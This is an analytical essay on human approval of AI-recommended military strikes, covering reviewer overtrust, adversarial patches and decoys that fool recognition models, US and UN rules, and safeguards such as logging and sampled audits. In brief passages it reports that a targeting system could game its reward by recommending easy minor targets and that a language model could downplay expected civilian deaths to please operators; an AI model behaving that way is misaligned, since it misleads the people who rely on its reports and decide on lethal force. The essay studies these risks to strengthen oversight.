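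Participants in both the aircraft and drone experiments decided before they saw the advice, as is often recommended for reviewers, and many still deferred to it. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation or showing the AI's input only on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But Shaw and Nave's participants also got the AI's help only if they asked for it, and they asked in more than half of the puzzles and then usually accepted its errors.

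Reviewers who judge the unmarked scene first may also notice things that the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow the options before a commander realises that anyone has made a choice. But analysts can't search every image themselves without losing the speed for which armies bought the software, so it makes more sense to reserve this method for the final identification of a target and for a random sample of the rest.

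If the system records reviewers' answers both before and after they see the software's label, investigators who later establish what was really there can count how often the software corrected a wrong answer and how often it led them to change a correct one. Independent evidence, such as a recent report from the ground or a new image from another sensor, is the best remedy for errors that the person and the model share. The reviewer should see this evidence before the software's label, because someone who already believes that a building is a barracks may interpret the evidence to fit that belief.

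## Why human authority is proposed as a safeguard, and the objections

Reviewers often accept the software's mistakes, so requiring a person's approval does not by itself make strikes accurate. There are several other arguments for human authority, and they don't all apply to the same failures.

### Seeing through tricks and supplying context

In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argues that people are a good defence against adversarial examples because the tricks are specific to machines. Small changes to an image can make a model label a turtle as a rifle, and a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car swerve into the wrong lane, but neither would fool a person. Danks expects such attacks in war, where the other side has time to prepare them and often controls the ground, so he recommends keeping people in or on the loop.

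He adds that this defence fails if nobody sees the image. Software increasingly sorts surveillance data before anyone looks at it, and some sensors pass on only what seems unusual and may not keep the original image. If a patch on the roof makes the software miss a launcher, the analyst gets no alert and has no reason to open the picture.

The argument works well for computed patterns and for the Russian trucks with zebra stripes. It is weaker for an inflatable tank, which is designed to fool people. It also applies to brittleness, since a person can usually recognise a tank under snow without having studied thousands of examples. It does not apply to an outdated record, because the building in the picture looks ordinary.

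An officer's knowledge of the context is a better safeguard against false records. The officer may know that a ceasefire starts at noon, that farmers are moving machinery for the harvest, or that Saturday is a school day in Iran. An officer who knows that a model was trained mostly on desert images can also discount its labels in a jungle, however high the displayed confidence. But this knowledge has to reach the person with authority, and the analyst's note about the Minab school did not reach that person.

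### Stopping an error that repeats

A faulty model makes the same mistake for every unit that uses it, whereas an analyst with a wrong idea of what a launcher looks like misjudges only their own share of the targets. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools the model can also copy it.

Suppose a campaign carries out 340 strikes a day, the rate reported for the Iran war, and a fault in the targeting model makes 2% of the targets wrong. The fault would cause about seven wrong strikes if someone noticed the pattern and withdrew the model after one day, and about 95 if that took two weeks.

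This is a good reason to let people switch a system off, whether the problem is brittleness, spoofing or misidentification. It does little to support requiring approval of each strike, because the person approving the fiftieth wrong target may know nothing about the first 49. Stopping the errors depends on how quickly somebody learns that the earlier strikes went wrong.

### Legal judgment and responsibility

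The laws of war require three kinds of judgment about an attack. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires verifying targets, limiting harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts the three principles.

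Software can help with distinction when a target is visibly military, as with a launcher in a field. Proportionality is different because no training set contains the right answer. How much civilian harm would be excessive for destroying one launcher depends partly on what the launcher could do later and partly on a moral judgment. A more accurate model would improve the estimate of harm but would not settle whether that harm is excessive.

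Brittleness causes a separate legal problem. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. When a model reports 97% confidence in its classification of an unfamiliar image, the attacker doesn't see the doubt that should have triggered this rule.

A person's involvement doesn't guarantee a careful judgment either. The officers who spoke to +972 said that commanders in Gaza had fixed in advance how many civilians could die for each junior militant, so nobody then had to judge each strike on a house individually. The law also doesn't require the judgment to be made seconds before impact. A commander could make it when launching a weapon, for a defined area and period. This is easier to justify for a missile fired at a warship in open water than for a drone that will search a town for hours.

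The last argument for human authority is that people can be held responsible. A court can punish an officer and an army can retrain or dismiss one, but neither can do this to a model in any useful sense. Knowing they may have to answer for a mistake gives people a reason to check, though it doesn't help them detect a decoy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for every engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended force.

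Naming a single responsible officer would stop everyone from assuming that somebody else had checked. It could also put all the blame on the last person to approve the strike, who may have had only a minute to decide and a false record to rely on. At Minab, that officer would have been the wrong person to answer for most of the errors. Someone also needs to be responsible for keeping the database current, and someone else for deciding whether the model is fit to use.

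### What US rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy, but criticised some of the revised definitions.

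The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that it has no agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations (UN) described it as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment varies with the setting. According to Tan, that level depends on factors such as what the weapon does, the time available, where the weapon operates and how it might fail. This flexibility is sensible as engineering, but it makes the rule hard to break, because almost any arrangement could be appropriate in some setting.

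The directive also does not ban any type of weapon. It only determines which systems need an extra review by senior officials before development, though according to Lawfare, many people inside and outside the Pentagon think it bans some weapons. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through that review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had granted waivers. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Tan infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the Pentagon has not said so directly.

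A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that a person has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. Tan gives a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. This matters because the swarm would be relying on its own recognition software just when the commander's information had gone out of date.

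The directive does not cover decision-support systems, and Tan notes that it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps by themselves would fit.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Tan wrote in late July that a 90-day review was still in progress. That review should have ended in early September, but no revised text appears to have been published since.

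Congress may write some of these rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft repeats the phrase about appropriate human judgment but adds requirements that an inspector could check:

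- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, with a fail-safe that returns it to manual control.
- The system must give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.
- The Pentagon's operational test office must confirm that it works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", which would cover spoofing.
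- The Pentagon must keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Pentagon's budget request, however, would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds. The office has already lost half its staff and would struggle to do the new work.

The draft also bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the draft does not. That omission allows the problem Danks describes, in which a person makes the final decision but software has shaped what the person believes. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly introduced other bills on military AI, and the committee included substantial parts of Kelly's in its draft.

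The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill on December 8, based on the committee's version and the one the House passed in July. The June provisions show what the committee wanted, but the final law may differ.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not drop the two restrictions, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to its competitors.

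Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because of brittleness. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the most capable models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that a country might one day need such weapons and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was about civil liberties, so better models would not remove it.

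Pentagon officials said they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. They objected in principle to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. The objection is also practical, because a commander can't safely plan around a tool that its maker might withdraw during a war.

The June memorandum applied the Pentagon's position to the whole industry. It bars companies from disabling models the government has deployed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. It also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

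Anthropic probably knew more than its customer about how Claude fails, so its warning should be taken seriously. But a contract is a weak way to impose a safety rule, because the customer can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did. A testing standard that applied to every supplier would avoid this problem. The dispute also had little to do with most current targeting. Anthropic had allowed Claude to be used in Maven, where people formally approve the strikes, and neither of its two restrictions covered that use.

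### The Red Cross and the United Nations talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that preserves "meaningful human control" over force. It argues in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of autonomous weapons are unlikely to know who or what the weapons will strike. Tan thinks "meaningful human control" is as ambiguous as the American phrase, but the ICRC attaches specific bans to it.

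Together with the UN, it renewed its call in August 2026 for a ban on weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and on weapons that target people, as JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes.

The ICRC's first proposed ban, on unpredictable autonomous weapons, is aimed at brittleness. Any recognition model may become unpredictable once the weather changes or an enemy starts to deceive it, so a treaty would need to specify the conditions in which a weapon counts as predictable. The second ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, reflects how hard it is to tell from a sensor whether a person is a fighter. The ICRC also objects on moral grounds that would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. One of its experts said autonomous weapons reduce human life to data and machine operations.

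The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. In a June paper, the ICRC (2026) urged states to start negotiating a new protocol at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference, which ended on November 21, instead gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

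The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

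Russia is right that the duty to distinguish civilians applies whatever weapon an army uses, but a protocol could specify details that the duty doesn't, such as how long a drone may search without a communications link or what test it must pass first. Even a strong protocol might leave much of the problem unaddressed, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Maven and Lavender would probably not be covered, since their recommendations go to people for approval.

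### When approval becomes a formality

Witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI is taking on more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. This concern extended beyond autonomous weapons. The experiments on reviewers and the Israeli officer's account of 20-second checks support their concern.

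Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a system rewarded for confirmed targets may learn to recommend minor ones because they are easy to confirm, and leave important ones off the list. Even a careful reviewer checking the recommendations one at a time would miss this error, because each recommendation would be correct. Someone has to examine the list as a whole and ask what is missing.

Human approval that is only a formality can become a real check if the reviewer has time and independent information. But a poor check can be worse than none, because a commander who believes that a person has examined every target may accept software that would otherwise seem too unreliable to use.

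### When there is no time

Sometimes a person is too slow. A ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles has no time to discuss each one, and Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against such attacks from its senior review. The exemption is for weapons that attack objects rather than people, and a missile heading for a ship is easier to identify than a fighter in a crowd. The Patriot shootdowns show that even these defensive systems can pose a serious risk to friendly aircraft.

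Most of the strikes in this debate are less urgent. At 340 targets a day, reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 85 hours, or 11 people working eight-hour shifts. Adding a second, independent review would bring the total to 22 people, a small number for a military with over 100,000 Maven users, though not all of them have the skills to review targets. When reviewers of planned strikes are short of time, it is usually because of the pace or staffing that commanders have chosen.

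Advocates of more autonomy reply that an enemy may let its weapons attack without human approval, and may then win engagements that depend on seconds against a side that requires it. This argument is strong for drones that lose their link, and Ukrainian units already have to choose whether to let such drones attack without approval. It is much weaker for attacks on buildings, because buildings don't move.

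Where seconds do matter, people can exercise authority in advance by limiting the type of target, the area and the time, and by requiring the weapon to break off the attack if it finds no matching target. These limits protect against some brittleness, because the commander can keep a system within conditions where it has worked. They protect less against spoofing, since an enemy can put decoys inside the approved area. They also can't account for a school bus that enters the area after launch.

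### When the person is the one who errs

People misidentified the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, and people kept the Minab school on a list of military sites. If software becomes more accurate than its reviewers, the reviewers' interventions could make matters worse. Whether they do depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and only ten are wrong. A good reviewer, like the better one in the launcher example, rejects 80% of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones. The review prevents eight wrong strikes and blocks about 50 correct ones. If all mistakes counted equally, the reviewer would be doing harm. But if a wrong strike is more than about six times as bad as a missed target, the review is worth having. In general, where $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $b$ the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects and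 $a$ the share of right ones, review is worthwhile if a wrong strike is at least

$$w=\frac{a(1-e)}{b\,e}$$

times as bad as a missed target. For a lax reviewer who rejects only 20% of the wrong targets, $w$ is about 25.

Most people would think that killing a family by mistake is more than six times as bad as letting a truck escape. They may not think so if the missed target is a launcher about to fire on a city. Unlike a mistaken strike, a mistaken refusal can often be reversed. The reviewer can ask for a new picture and approve the strike an hour later.

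As software improves, $e$ falls and the accuracy argument for review weakens. The arguments from law and responsibility don't depend on $e$ in this way. So someone who supports human authority only because today's models are brittle should be willing to give it up if models stop being brittle, while someone who thinks a person must answer for a killing would still support it.

### When AI does the checking

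AI may also prevent errors that people make. Software could compare a target with recent images and public maps, and Central Command has already added such checks to Maven. Software isn't subject to fatigue, and it can recheck every record overnight. A ban on AI in targeting would eliminate this benefit.

But this is no reason to remove the person, because the software can be allowed to object to a strike but not to approve one. A false objection would then delay a strike but couldn't cause one. The checking software also needs to be independent of the software that proposed the target because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn, a language model may tell operators what they want to hear, for example by playing down expected civilian deaths that would complicate a mission.

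Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, argued in O'Connor's Newsweek article of November 2026 that checking results matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. The strikes at Minab and in Gaza support his view. People approved them, so a rule that people must decide would have changed nothing. Routinely checking past strikes might have exposed stale records or bad assumptions earlier.

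Still, checking results can't help the victims of the first mistake, and it is useful only if someone has the authority to act on the findings. The checkers can also repeat the error if they rely on the same record that led to the strike. Lewis's argument is best read as an objection to relying on approval alone, since an army can require a person to decide and also check the results.

### What real authority would need

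In the earlier example of the launcher parked beside a warehouse that used to be a barracks, several conditions must be met before the request reaches the commander if the commander's approval is to be more than a formality.

A commander needs enough time to check a target, and how much should depend on the target. A warehouse can't move, so a strike on it can wait for a proper check. A mobile launcher may leave in ten minutes. A shorter check may be acceptable if the launcher is in an open field, but if it is beside a building that may now be a clinic, the commander should sometimes let it leave.

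Evidence has to come from outside the system that made the recommendation. For the warehouse, this might be a recent report from someone who has seen who goes in, shown on screen with its date and source.

Commanders must have a realistic option to refuse a target. If the commander doesn't answer in time, the system should hold fire, and nobody should rate officers by how many targets they approve. Counting refusals is a rough way to check whether officers are using that option. The good reviewer described above would turn down nearly 60 targets in 1,000, even though only ten were wrong. An officer who has approved 1,000 in a row may be failing to refuse bad targets, or may have had an unusually good list. Adding a few test targets with known answers would help show which.

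The commander also has to know the conditions under which the software has passed its tests. If testers have tried a version only in summer, the commander should treat its labels in snow as tips for an analyst to investigate, not as identifications. Testers should try every new version against decoys and adversarial patches as well as in bad weather.

Logs should record which version of the model ran, what data it used, what the reviewer saw and for how long, and which targets people rejected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also keep the model's written reasoning, which could help investigators if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They ask for research and purchasing rules to ensure that it does, since a plausible explanation written after the fact could mislead an inquiry.

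After a strike, people outside the unit should establish what was at the target. They can't investigate every strike, but they can investigate a random sample. If 3% of strikes hit the wrong target, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors. At 340 strikes a day, investigating one in 20 would produce that sample in about six days. The investigators would need the authority to suspend a model, correct the database or remove similar targets from the next day's list without waiting for a final report.
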